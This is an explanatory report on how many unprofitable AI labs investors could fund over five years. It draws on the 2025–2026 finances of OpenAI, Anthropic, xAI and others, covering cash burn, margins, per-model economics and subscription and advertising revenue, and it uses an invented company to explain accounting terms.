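# How many unprofitable AI labs investors can fund for five years, and what a stall in AI progress would do to their finances

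## Which AI labs lose money, and what the question asks

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known independent ones; Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX run others inside much larger businesses. All of them pay for compute, meaning owned or rented chips and data centres and the electricity to run them. They use compute for training, which produces a new model, and for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. A lab pays for training before it knows whether customers want the new model, and its inference costs rise with every question users ask.

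Subscriptions, advertising and business contracts cover only part of the costs of unprofitable AI labs. At OpenAI they cover less than half. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, which puts costs near $23.5 billion. Investors have covered gaps like this because they expect later models to earn far more. The number of such companies they could fund for five years depends on two very uncertain inputs, and a stall in AI progress would affect both.

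### The basic terms

Larch is an invented company that sells access to one AI model. The table below shows one year of Larch's finances in millions of dollars, both as an accountant records them and as changes in its bank balance. The table leaves out taxes, interest and late payments.

| Item | Accounts | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from customers | 100 | 100 |
| Direct cost of serving them | −60 | −60 |
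| Research and training | −90 | −90 |
| Sales and office costs, in cash | −20 | −20 |
| Staff pay in the form of shares | −10 | 0 |
| **Operating result** | **−80** | **−70** |
| Chips bought on the last day of the year | 0 | −30 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−180** | **−100** |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Larch keeps 40 of every 100 dollars, so its gross margin is 40%. As a real example, Anthropic's gross margin was reportedly −94% in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 to serve each dollar of sales, according to *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a study for the data firm PitchBook. The margin was about 40% by 2025, and PitchBook (2026) later estimated roughly 44% for the second quarter of 2026.

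A company with a healthy gross margin can still lose money. Larch spends three times its gross profit on research and staff, so it has an operating loss of $80 million. An operating loss is the amount by which all running costs, including research and pay in shares, exceed revenue. Larch's net loss, which also includes every other gain and charge, is $180 million.

Cash burn (also called negative free cash flow) is the cash a company spends on operations and investment beyond what it receives from customers. Larch burns $100 million a year. That is more than its operating loss because Larch paid for the chips up front, while accountants spread their cost over the years of use. If Larch has $250 million in the bank and keeps burning cash at the same rate, its runway, the time until the money runs out, is two and a half years.

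### Why net loss misleads

Larch's $100 million charge for convertible notes used no cash. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares of the borrowing company on terms fixed in advance. When the shares become more valuable, the notes do too, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss. Larch had borrowed $50 million this way. Its shares then tripled in value, which raised the value of the notes to $150 million, and Larch recorded the $100 million increase as a loss.

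Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show the same pattern. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses on record for any company. Of that loss, $72.4 billion was a charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), which reports on the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering. The operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

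In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic is profitable and that the notes are in effect already shares. The case for treating the notes as shares is strong, since nobody expects Anthropic to settle them with $72 billion in cash. Calling Anthropic profitable goes a little far, because the $3.9 billion is cash from operations before any spending on equipment, and the operating result was still slightly negative. The charge on the notes does matter to the other shareholders, because the noteholders' gain leaves each existing share with a smaller part of the company, but it has almost no bearing on how long Anthropic's money will last.

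OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap between net and operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the net loss at $60.4 billion, nearly three times the operating loss of $20.92 billion, and attributes the difference of about $40 billion to revaluing convertible notes and preferred shares. Judged by operating loss alone, OpenAI still lost heavily, while Anthropic looks close to break-even.

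Items outside a company's main business can also reduce its profit. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, operating income rose 30% in the third quarter of 2026 while net income fell 24%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes most of the fall to Alphabet's stakes in other companies, which lost $8.7 billion after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier.

Operating losses are also hard to compare, because companies often publish an "adjusted" figure that excludes pay in shares. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reported an OpenAI loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter in which Dina reported $13.5 billion, and share-based pay probably accounts for the difference. The larger figure is the one to compare with Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the same three months.

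Cash burn matters most for funding, because it is the amount investors have to replace. Operating loss is the better guide to whether the business could ever support itself.

### Who pays for the losses

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone labs with no profitable parent company, so outside investors have to cover the costs that revenue from customers does not. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

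Anthropic is harder to classify because it can move in and out of the money-losing group from one quarter to the next. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

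Anthropic still needs investors. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reported a public sale of $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares directly. About $117.6 billion of the total went to Anthropic, before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

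**Labs inside profitable groups.** Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta runs its own lab. Neither lab has to persuade investors to fund AI on its own merits, and outsiders cannot see how much either loses. Rolfes leaves Google and Meta out of the PitchBook ranking because nobody can value, buy or sell their AI work separately from the rest of the company. Meta pays for its lab out of advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 26% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Ad Revenue Growth Outpaces Alphabet’s Google Search & Other at 26%* (2026).

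A profitable parent company can also burn cash. Alphabet earned $26.2 billion in that quarter, but its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion because it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. It also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), so it is now raising money in the same capital markets as the standalone labs.

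**xAI inside SpaceX.** SpaceX, the rocket and satellite internet company, bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. The combined company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put the revenue of its AI segment at $7.56 billion. Much of that revenue is not typical of an AI lab, because the segment also includes the social network X and the coding tool Cursor, and leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Some of Anthropic's and Google's costs are therefore revenue for SpaceX.

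EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports $16.44 billion of capital spending on AI in the same three months, more than twice the segment's revenue. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q for the Quarter Ended September 30, 2026* (2026) lists $51.3 billion of cash. That would pay for about three more quarters of AI capital spending at the same pace if no other money came in, though the satellite business earns an operating profit.

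**Young labs with little or no revenue.** Since 2024, researchers have left the large labs to start their own, often raising a billion dollars or more before they have a product. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in several of these labs, counts more than 40, which have raised over $40 billion in total. The best known is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, and Rolfes still put its revenue at zero in early 2026.

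Most of these companies are not strictly frontier labs, because they have not yet trained a model close in capability to the best ones, but they compete for the same investors. Including them greatly changes the number of labs investors can fund, because a start-up that needs $1 billion and a company that needs hundreds of billions each count as one.

Chinese AI developers have the same kinds of funding. Alibaba builds its Qwen models inside a large e-commerce and cloud group. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek and paid for its early work. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares on the Hong Kong exchange in January 2026. Much of the capital for Chinese developers comes from different investors, partly because US Treasury rules have restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025. A shortage of American funding would therefore not affect them in the same way, and they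 could keep competing on price while American labs were cutting back.

### The question as a ratio

The number of money-losing labs that investors can carry for five years is roughly:

*capital available to money-losing labs over five years ÷ capital that each lab needs over the same five years*

The top number covers new shares, loans and money from business partners. The bottom number is a lab's total cash burn over the period, less the cash it already holds. (One could count existing cash in the top number instead, but not in both places.)

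Dividing the money available by the average lab's need hides how unequal the labs' needs are. Suppose investors will supply $500 billion, and five labs need $300 billion, $100 billion and three times $50 billion. The average need is $110 billion, so the ratio is about four and a half. If investors back the most expensive lab first, the remaining $200 billion can fund three of the others. If they turn that lab down, they can fund the other four for $250 billion and leave half the money unspent. The result depends on which labs investors choose as well as on how much money they have.

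Both inputs also change quickly. In March 2026 Rolfes cited a projection that OpenAI would burn about $14 billion that year, less than a third of what the company now expects. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to fill it in early December.

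A capability stall is a period in which new models stop being noticeably more useful than old ones. It would probably reduce the maximum number of unprofitable labs that investors can fund, because they are paying for growth that has not happened yet. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion a year. If closing that gap depends on better models, a stall would remove much of the reason to buy the shares.

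A stall in AI progress could either shrink or widen a lab's operating loss. If Larch's models and its rivals' models stopped improving, Larch might cut research and training from $90 million to $30 million, which would reduce its operating loss from $80 million to $20 million. But customers who see no difference between companies' models will look for the cheapest. If price cuts reduced Larch's revenue from $100 million to $60 million, its gross margin would fall to zero and it would lose $60 million even after the cut in research and training. If Larch had also already signed contracts for the computing that its research was going to use, it could not make that cut, and the loss would reach $120 million.

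Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion in early November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

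## What it costs to stay at the frontier

The fullest public record of a frontier lab's costs comes from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025. OpenAI did not publish them, but the technology writer Ed Zitron saw them and reported the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The table shows 2024 and 2025 in billions of dollars, along with what Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier, charged it in 2025.

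| Line | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× | |
| Cost of revenue (serving customers) | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× | 0.04 |
| **Total costs** | **12.48** | **33.98** | **2.7×** | **17.21** |
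| **Operating loss** | **8.78** | **20.92** | **2.4×** | |

Microsoft's charges made up half of OpenAI's spending, and most of those charges were probably for renting computing power. Weak sales did not cause OpenAI's loss, since its revenue was $13 billion, $3 billion above its target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its costs. It lost $2.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. Its total loss still grew, because revenue rose faster than the loss per dollar fell.

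### Research and training runs

Research and development cost OpenAI more than its entire revenue in 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, had tried to itemise this spending before the accounts came out. They wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development and has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Their total was about $15 billion:

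- $8.3 billion for research compute, plus $0.6 billion for networking and other computing costs
- $4.6 billion for staff
- about $1 billion for data, including fees to human experts and practice environments in which models learn by trial and error
- $0.4 billion for offices and administration

The audited figure is $4 billion higher. Microsoft alone charged $10.6 billion under this heading, so at least part of the difference is probably compute.

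Labs first use research compute for many experiments, often on small models, to find out which methods and data are worth using. They then do a final training run, the long computation that produces the model they will sell. OpenAI reports the cost of both as a single line in its accounts.

The cost of a model's final training run can be a poor guide to the total cost of developing it. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

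Anthropic's costs in 2025 followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $9.7 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Research compute accounted for $4.1 billion, inference for $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else for $2.9 billion. The estimate is rougher than the OpenAI figures because it relies on press reports of Anthropic's projections.

Smaller developers spend far less on research compute. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu, spent $183 million in the first six. Annualized, those sums are about 5% and 9% of Anthropic's research compute spending. They were still large for companies with so few customers. MiniMax's total costs were six times its revenue, and Z.ai's were nearly twelve times.

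### Inference, and the cost of free users

An AI lab pays for every answer its models generate, whereas a software company can usually serve one more customer for almost nothing. OpenAI's cost of revenue nearly tripled in 2025, to $7.5 billion.

OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Sevilla and colleagues cite press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. The remaining roughly $4 billion is about $5 a year for each free user.

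Where OpenAI records that $4 billion affects how profitable it looks. The audited cost of revenue implies a gross margin of 43%, but the reported margin was about 33% when all inference was counted, including inference for free users. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI books the free users' share as sales and marketing, on the reasoning that free use is its main form of advertising. That would help explain why sales and marketing expenses grew fivefold. But Microsoft charged only $0.53 billion under sales and marketing, so either other cloud companies ran most of the free service or OpenAI spent far more on ordinary marketing than Sevilla and colleagues assumed.

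Products that labs offer cheaply or for free can quickly become expensive for them. In November 2025 people were making almost seven million videos a day with Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that about 330 million videos had cost OpenAI roughly $250 million, and revenue was probably very small. OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026.

### Pay for researchers

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and the labs bid for them against each other and against start-ups founded by former lab researchers.

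Visa filings suggest that base salaries at OpenAI averaged about $310,000 in 2025 and ranged from $150,000 to $685,000. Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, lists salaries of up to $1.27 million. OpenAI had about 3,500 employees on average in the later part of the year. Adding 40% for benefits, as Sevilla and colleagues do, gives a cash payroll of about $1.5 billion a year.

Share awards were four times as large. OpenAI granted its staff $6 billion of stock in 2025, an average of about $1.7 million each for those 3,500 people, though senior researchers get much more than office staff.

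The labs can afford to stay at the frontier because they employ few people for their revenue. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic had about $14 million of revenue per employee in May 2026 and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public companies. At most companies with similar revenue, wages would be a much larger share of total costs.

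When a company pays wages in shares, its existing shareholders bear the cost. Larch, the invented company, paid $10 million of wages in shares. If investors value Larch at $1 billion, the new shares amount to about 1% of the company, and each existing owner's stake shrinks by about 1%. Larch keeps the $10 million in cash, so it can operate longer before its money runs out.

OpenAI's share-based pay for the third quarter of 2026 was probably about $2.6 billion, judging by the two published versions of its operating loss. That is a rate of more than $10 billion a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking, it would dilute the other shareholders by about 0.8% a year. At half that valuation, the same pay would dilute them by 1.6%, and employees might start asking for cash instead.

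Leaving out costs like these makes OpenAI's losses look much smaller. *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), citing the Financial Times, put the 2025 loss at about $8 billion after removing share awards, Microsoft computing credits and other items that used no cash. That figure is useful for estimating how fast OpenAI used cash. The $20.9 billion is closer to what the business cost to run, although TechSpot wrote that $8 billion better reflects OpenAI's underlying operations. OpenAI still used the computing and its staff's work, and once it uses up its credits, it has to pay for the next year's computing some other way.

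### Whether each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that losses like these can hide a sound business. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (Dubach, 2025) quotes a conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison in which Amodei suggested that people "consider each model to be a company", which spends money on training in one year and earns revenue the next.

The table shows Amodei's example in billions of dollars. Each model costs ten times as much to train as the last one and brings in twice its training cost. Amodei gave the third model's training cost but not its revenue, so its profit in the table is an estimate that uses the same doubling.

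| Year | Revenue from the model trained the year before | Cost of training the next model | Company's result | Eventual profit on the model trained that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 2025 | 2 | 10 | −8 | 10 |

Every model is profitable, but the company loses more each year. By the end of 2025 its losses total $8.9 billion. If it then stopped training new models, the third model would bring in $20 billion in 2026, more than enough to cover those losses. If it trained a $100 billion model instead, it would lose $80 billion that year.

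The example leaves out the cost of inference. Amodei acknowledged this and suggested that it does not change the basic picture, but it can. Let *m* be a model's lifetime revenue divided by its development cost, *g* the gross margin, and *x* the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. Then:

- a model earns back its development cost if *g* × *m* is more than 1
- the whole company makes a profit if *g* × *m* is more than *x*

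Amodei's example has *m* = 2 and *x* = 10, and in effect sets *g* at 100%. With *m* = 2, a model needs a gross margin above 50% to pay for itself. At 40%, roughly Anthropic's margin in 2025, the $10 billion model would earn a gross profit of $8 billion and lose $2 billion. It would need $25 billion in revenue to break even.

Dubach argues that a lab has to earn its revenue from a model before a rival offers something as good. If free open-weight models catch up within six months, the lab may never earn double its training cost. Each new model also has to be so much better than the last that customers will pay several times more in total. Amodei accepts that progress could stop, in which case a lab would take a one-time loss on its last big investment.

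### What GPT-5 earned back

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and replaced it as the flagship model with GPT-5.2 on 11 December, about four months later. Outsiders don't know what GPT-5 earned by itself, so they counted what all of OpenAI's products earned during those months, including ChatGPT and older models.

The revenue estimate for the period, about $6.1 billion, assumes steady growth between two monthly figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year.

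The article bases its inference estimate on a reported gross margin of 33% for the year, which implies about $8.8 billion of inference costs. It allocates those costs to GPT-5's months in proportion to revenue, which gives $4.1 billion, and adds $0.2 billion for servers and networking. That leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. The first version, published in January 2026, put the margin near 50%. A March update raised the estimate of inference costs, based on new information from people familiar with the matter.

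Other running costs used up the gross profit. They included an estimated $1.2 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative costs. The staff figure depends on a guess that 40% of employees' time and stock compensation went to running products rather than to research. On these numbers, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for research and before giving Microsoft its share of revenue, which was about 20%, though neither company has confirmed the exact rate.

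Research spending was the hardest cost to assign to GPT-5, because some of the work behind the model began with earlier models and some of the spending in 2025 was for later ones. The estimate counts only research spending between the release of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April and GPT-5's release. Because research spending was growing about 2.3-fold a year, the estimate assigns those months 35% of its $15 billion total, or about $5 billion. GPT-5's gross profit covered around two fifths of that. At the same monthly profit, it would have needed ten or eleven months to cover all of it.

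Using the audited accounts raises both GPT-5's research cost and its gross profit. Taking 35% of audited research spending gives a cost of $6.7 billion, and a 43% gross margin gives a gross profit of $2.6 billion. GPT-5 still earned back about two fifths of its research cost.

The method may overstate GPT-5's profitability, because it counts money that customers paid for older models as GPT-5's revenue. It may also understate it, since some of the research will help to build later models. When Sevilla and colleagues extended the period to include GPT-5.2's first three months, gross profit rose to about $4 billion and development costs rose to more than $7 billion.

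GPT-5's short life was partly due to competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. One analysis compares a frontier model to equipment that loses its value very quickly, and its owner has to earn the money back before someone sells a better one.

They still do not call GPT-5 a bad investment, for several reasons:

- A better model attracts customers and helps a lab raise money, even if the model itself loses money.
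- Sales costs usually grow more slowly than revenue, so a decent gross margin can turn into a profit as a company grows.
- OpenAI could earn more from advertising and business customers, and running a model of a given quality gets much cheaper every year.
- Investors have waited a long time before. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, in 2023.

The Uber comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than 40% of what Uber lost in those 14 years. The other reasons are better, but they all depend on revenue growing faster than the cost of the next model.

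Estimates of OpenAI's gross margin still vary. In 2024, the research company FutureSearch forecast that the margin would stay above 50%. It later concluded that this was true on average across all models, but not for frontier models. Business contracts and customers switching to cheaper, older models kept the average up. A lab may therefore earn its best margins on models whose development it paid for long ago, which is roughly what one would expect from Amodei's argument.

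Anthropic's recent results are better evidence for Amodei's view. Over the second and third quarters of 2026, it had revenue of about $28.6 billion and operating costs of about $28.1 billion, including all research on future models, so its customers paid for both its current models and the next ones. In the formula's terms, Anthropic had raised *g* × *m* to about *x*, at least for those six months.

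### Why OpenAI lost so much more than Anthropic

OpenAI's operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding combined, as Dina notes. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was $567 million, about $13 billion smaller, because it had $7 billion more revenue and $6 billion lower costs.

The table splits the costs, in billions of dollars, as far as public figures allow. Anthropic's share-based pay is the gap between its operating result and the $2.5 billion adjusted profit reported in Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, minus the donation charge. OpenAI's compute figure is a quarter of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of the year, so the true figure is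 probably higher and "everything else" lower.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Compute | about 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Share-based pay | about 2.6 | about 1.1 |
| Donation matching | 0 | 2.0 |
| Everything else | about 8.4 | about 4.5 |
| **Operating result** | **−13.5** | **−0.6** |

The two companies differ most in how much revenue they get from their computing. Anthropic took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute, and OpenAI about $0.80. Part of the gap comes from free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025, while Anthropic earns more of its money from businesses. The split between research and inference computing probably matters too, but neither company has published it for the quarter.

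"Everything else" covers cash salaries, data, marketing, administration and whatever OpenAI still owes Microsoft under their deal. Marketing is probably a large part of the difference, since OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025.

Timing also helped Anthropic. It usually books computing 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher, and its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. Sales outgrew the capacity it had planned for, which raised its revenue per dollar of compute. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the figure rose from under $0.70 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025, Anthropic earned less per dollar of compute than OpenAI does now.

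The shortage also cost Anthropic money. It rented about half of its third-quarter compute at short notice, and its compute spending rose from 48% to 58% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic would have had no operating loss if the short-notice capacity had been about 11% cheaper. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost it another $600 million compared with the quarter before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

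In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) calculates that Anthropic's compute spending has quadrupled each year from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has been tripling. If Anthropic's revenue grows more slowly than its compute spending, its losses could become more like OpenAI's.

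## Revenue from subscribers, advertising and business customers

About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and half from businesses, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026). Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. For every dollar OpenAI spent in the third quarter of 2026, subscribers paid roughly 20 cents, business customers and developers 21 cents, and advertisers 1 cent. The rest was its operating loss. The advertising figure is an estimate based on how fast ads were selling in late August.

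Friar's split between consumer and business revenue is consistent with the company's other figures. She said consumer revenue had grown 20% in a quarter and business revenue had doubled, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $4.2 billion from consumers and $2.5 billion from businesses. These add up to the $6.7 billion total in 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026).

That growth did not reduce OpenAI's total loss. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters, but costs excluding share-based pay rose by about $4.1 billion.

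### Users and subscribers

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). In early December OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users.

OpenAI reported 50 million subscribers in February and has since reported 100 million, but Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, points out that the first count covered only consumers, while the second includes business plans. OpenAI has not said how many of the 100 million are business seats. The widely repeated estimate that only 5% of users pay is based on the February count. 数码速览's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026) seems to have reached it by dividing that count by the number of users in August.

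A better estimate of the share of ChatGPT users who paid in the third quarter is 8.5%, slightly more than in the second. According to 孙, ChatGPT gained about 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones that quarter, so about a tenth of the added users were paying.

Claude has far fewer consumer users, and little public data exists on them. An analyst at the research firm Emarketer called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. PitchBook estimated in June 2026 that businesses provided 80% of Anthropic's revenue. If the other 20% was all consumer subscriptions, they brought in about $3.4 billion in the third quarter, equivalent to 57 million people paying $20 a month. Claude probably has far fewer subscribers than that, so either many of them are on more expensive plans or some of the 20% comes from elsewhere.

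Alphabet said in February 2026 that its Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users. Monthly user counts run higher than weekly ones for the same product, so Gemini trailed ChatGPT by more than the difference between their reported figures. Alphabet sells its AI plans together with online storage and does not report how many people pay for Gemini itself.

### Prices and cancellations

In early 2026, ChatGPT's main plans in the United States were Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200. OpenAI added a $500 plan in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). Claude Pro costs $20 and Claude Max starts at $100. Google's standard AI plan costs about $20.

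ChatGPT subscribers pay an average of about $18 a month. This estimate is OpenAI's $5 billion of consumer revenue for the third quarter, minus about $0.25 billion from advertising, divided by an average of 89 million paying users and by three months. The true average for consumers is somewhat higher, because some of the 89 million are business users whose fees count as business revenue.

Paying users grew by about 28% during the quarter, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Many of the new subscribers paid for only part of the quarter, and some probably chose the $8 plan.

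OpenAI does not publish its cancellation rate, which strongly affects how long subscription income would last without new customers. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, OpenAI lost about 13 million in the third quarter and needed 35 million new ones to grow by 22 million. At that rate, 100 million subscribers would shrink to 54 million within a year if sign-ups stopped. If 3% cancelled each month, 69 million would remain.

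### The subscription arithmetic

The yearly profit on a chatbot, before research, marketing and office costs, is:

*paying users × (price − cost of serving a paying user) − free users × cost of serving a free user*

For ChatGPT, reasonable starting values are:

- 1.2 billion users, of whom 8.5% pay
- an average price of $18 a month, or $216 a year
- $6 a month, or $72 a year, to serve a subscriber
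- $5 a year to serve a free user

Both serving costs are based on 2025, when inference for paying customers cost OpenAI roughly a third of its revenue, or $6 out of $18. Cheaper inference may have lowered both since then, but 数码速览 reports that OpenAI removed its limits on free text chats in August 2026 and gave free users a button for slower, more careful answers.

The table gives the result in billions of dollars a year, rounded, when one value changes and the others stay the same.

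| Case | Subscriptions | Serving subscribers | Serving free users | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 22.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | **9.2** |
| 5% of users pay | 13.0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | **2.9** |
| 12% of users pay | 31.1 | 10.4 | 5.3 | **15.5** |
| Free users cost twice as much | 22.0 | 7.3 | 11.0 | **3.7** |
| Subscribers use twice as much compute | 22.0 | 14.7 | 5.5 | **1.9** |
| One subscriber in ten uses ten times as much | 22.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | **2.6** |
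| Subscribers use three times as much compute | 22.0 | 22.0 | 5.5 | **−5.5** |

With the starting values, ChatGPT covers the cost of serving its users if at least 3.4% of them pay. Each extra percentage point of paying users adds about $1.8 billion a year.

The $9.2 billion left over is less than half of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. At the third-quarter rate, its operating loss is $54 billion a year. To cover that loss with subscriptions alone, OpenAI would need about 39% of its users to pay, assuming other costs don't rise.

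### Why agents make a flat price risky

A flat monthly price works when most customers use much less than they could. Gyms depend on this, and early chatbots did too because their users could only read and type so much in a day. An agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without supervision, removes that limit because it can keep working while its user sleeps. Each step is another call to the model, often resending all the earlier material.

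OpenAI launched an agent called Dots in September 2026 and has since offered it to Plus subscribers worldwide. The journalist Casey Newton used it to help fill out an insurance broker's form, and it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This work takes far more computing than answering a question about insurance.

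Suppose a $20-a-month plan has 100 subscribers. Those who only chat cost $3 a month to serve, and those who run agents cost $60. If 10 of them run agents, the average cost is $8.70 and the plan is very profitable. If 30 do, the average is $20.10 and the plan loses money.

Raising the price can make this worse, because the light users who subsidize everyone else may leave. If the lab charges $25 and half of the 70 light users leave, the remaining 65 subscribers cost an average of $29.30 each.

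Labs have already had trouble with heavy use of fixed-price subscriptions. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it much more than expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers in August 2025, after one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the service.

Usage limits cap what a lab spends on the customers who cost the most to serve, and a $500 plan recovers more of that cost. Labs can also charge subscribers for computing beyond a set allowance. These measures make a subscription more like a business contract, and customers who have to track their usage may use the product less.

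### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to more than 40 countries by the end of August, according to *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan see the ads. OpenAI says it labels them, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let advertisers see private conversations.

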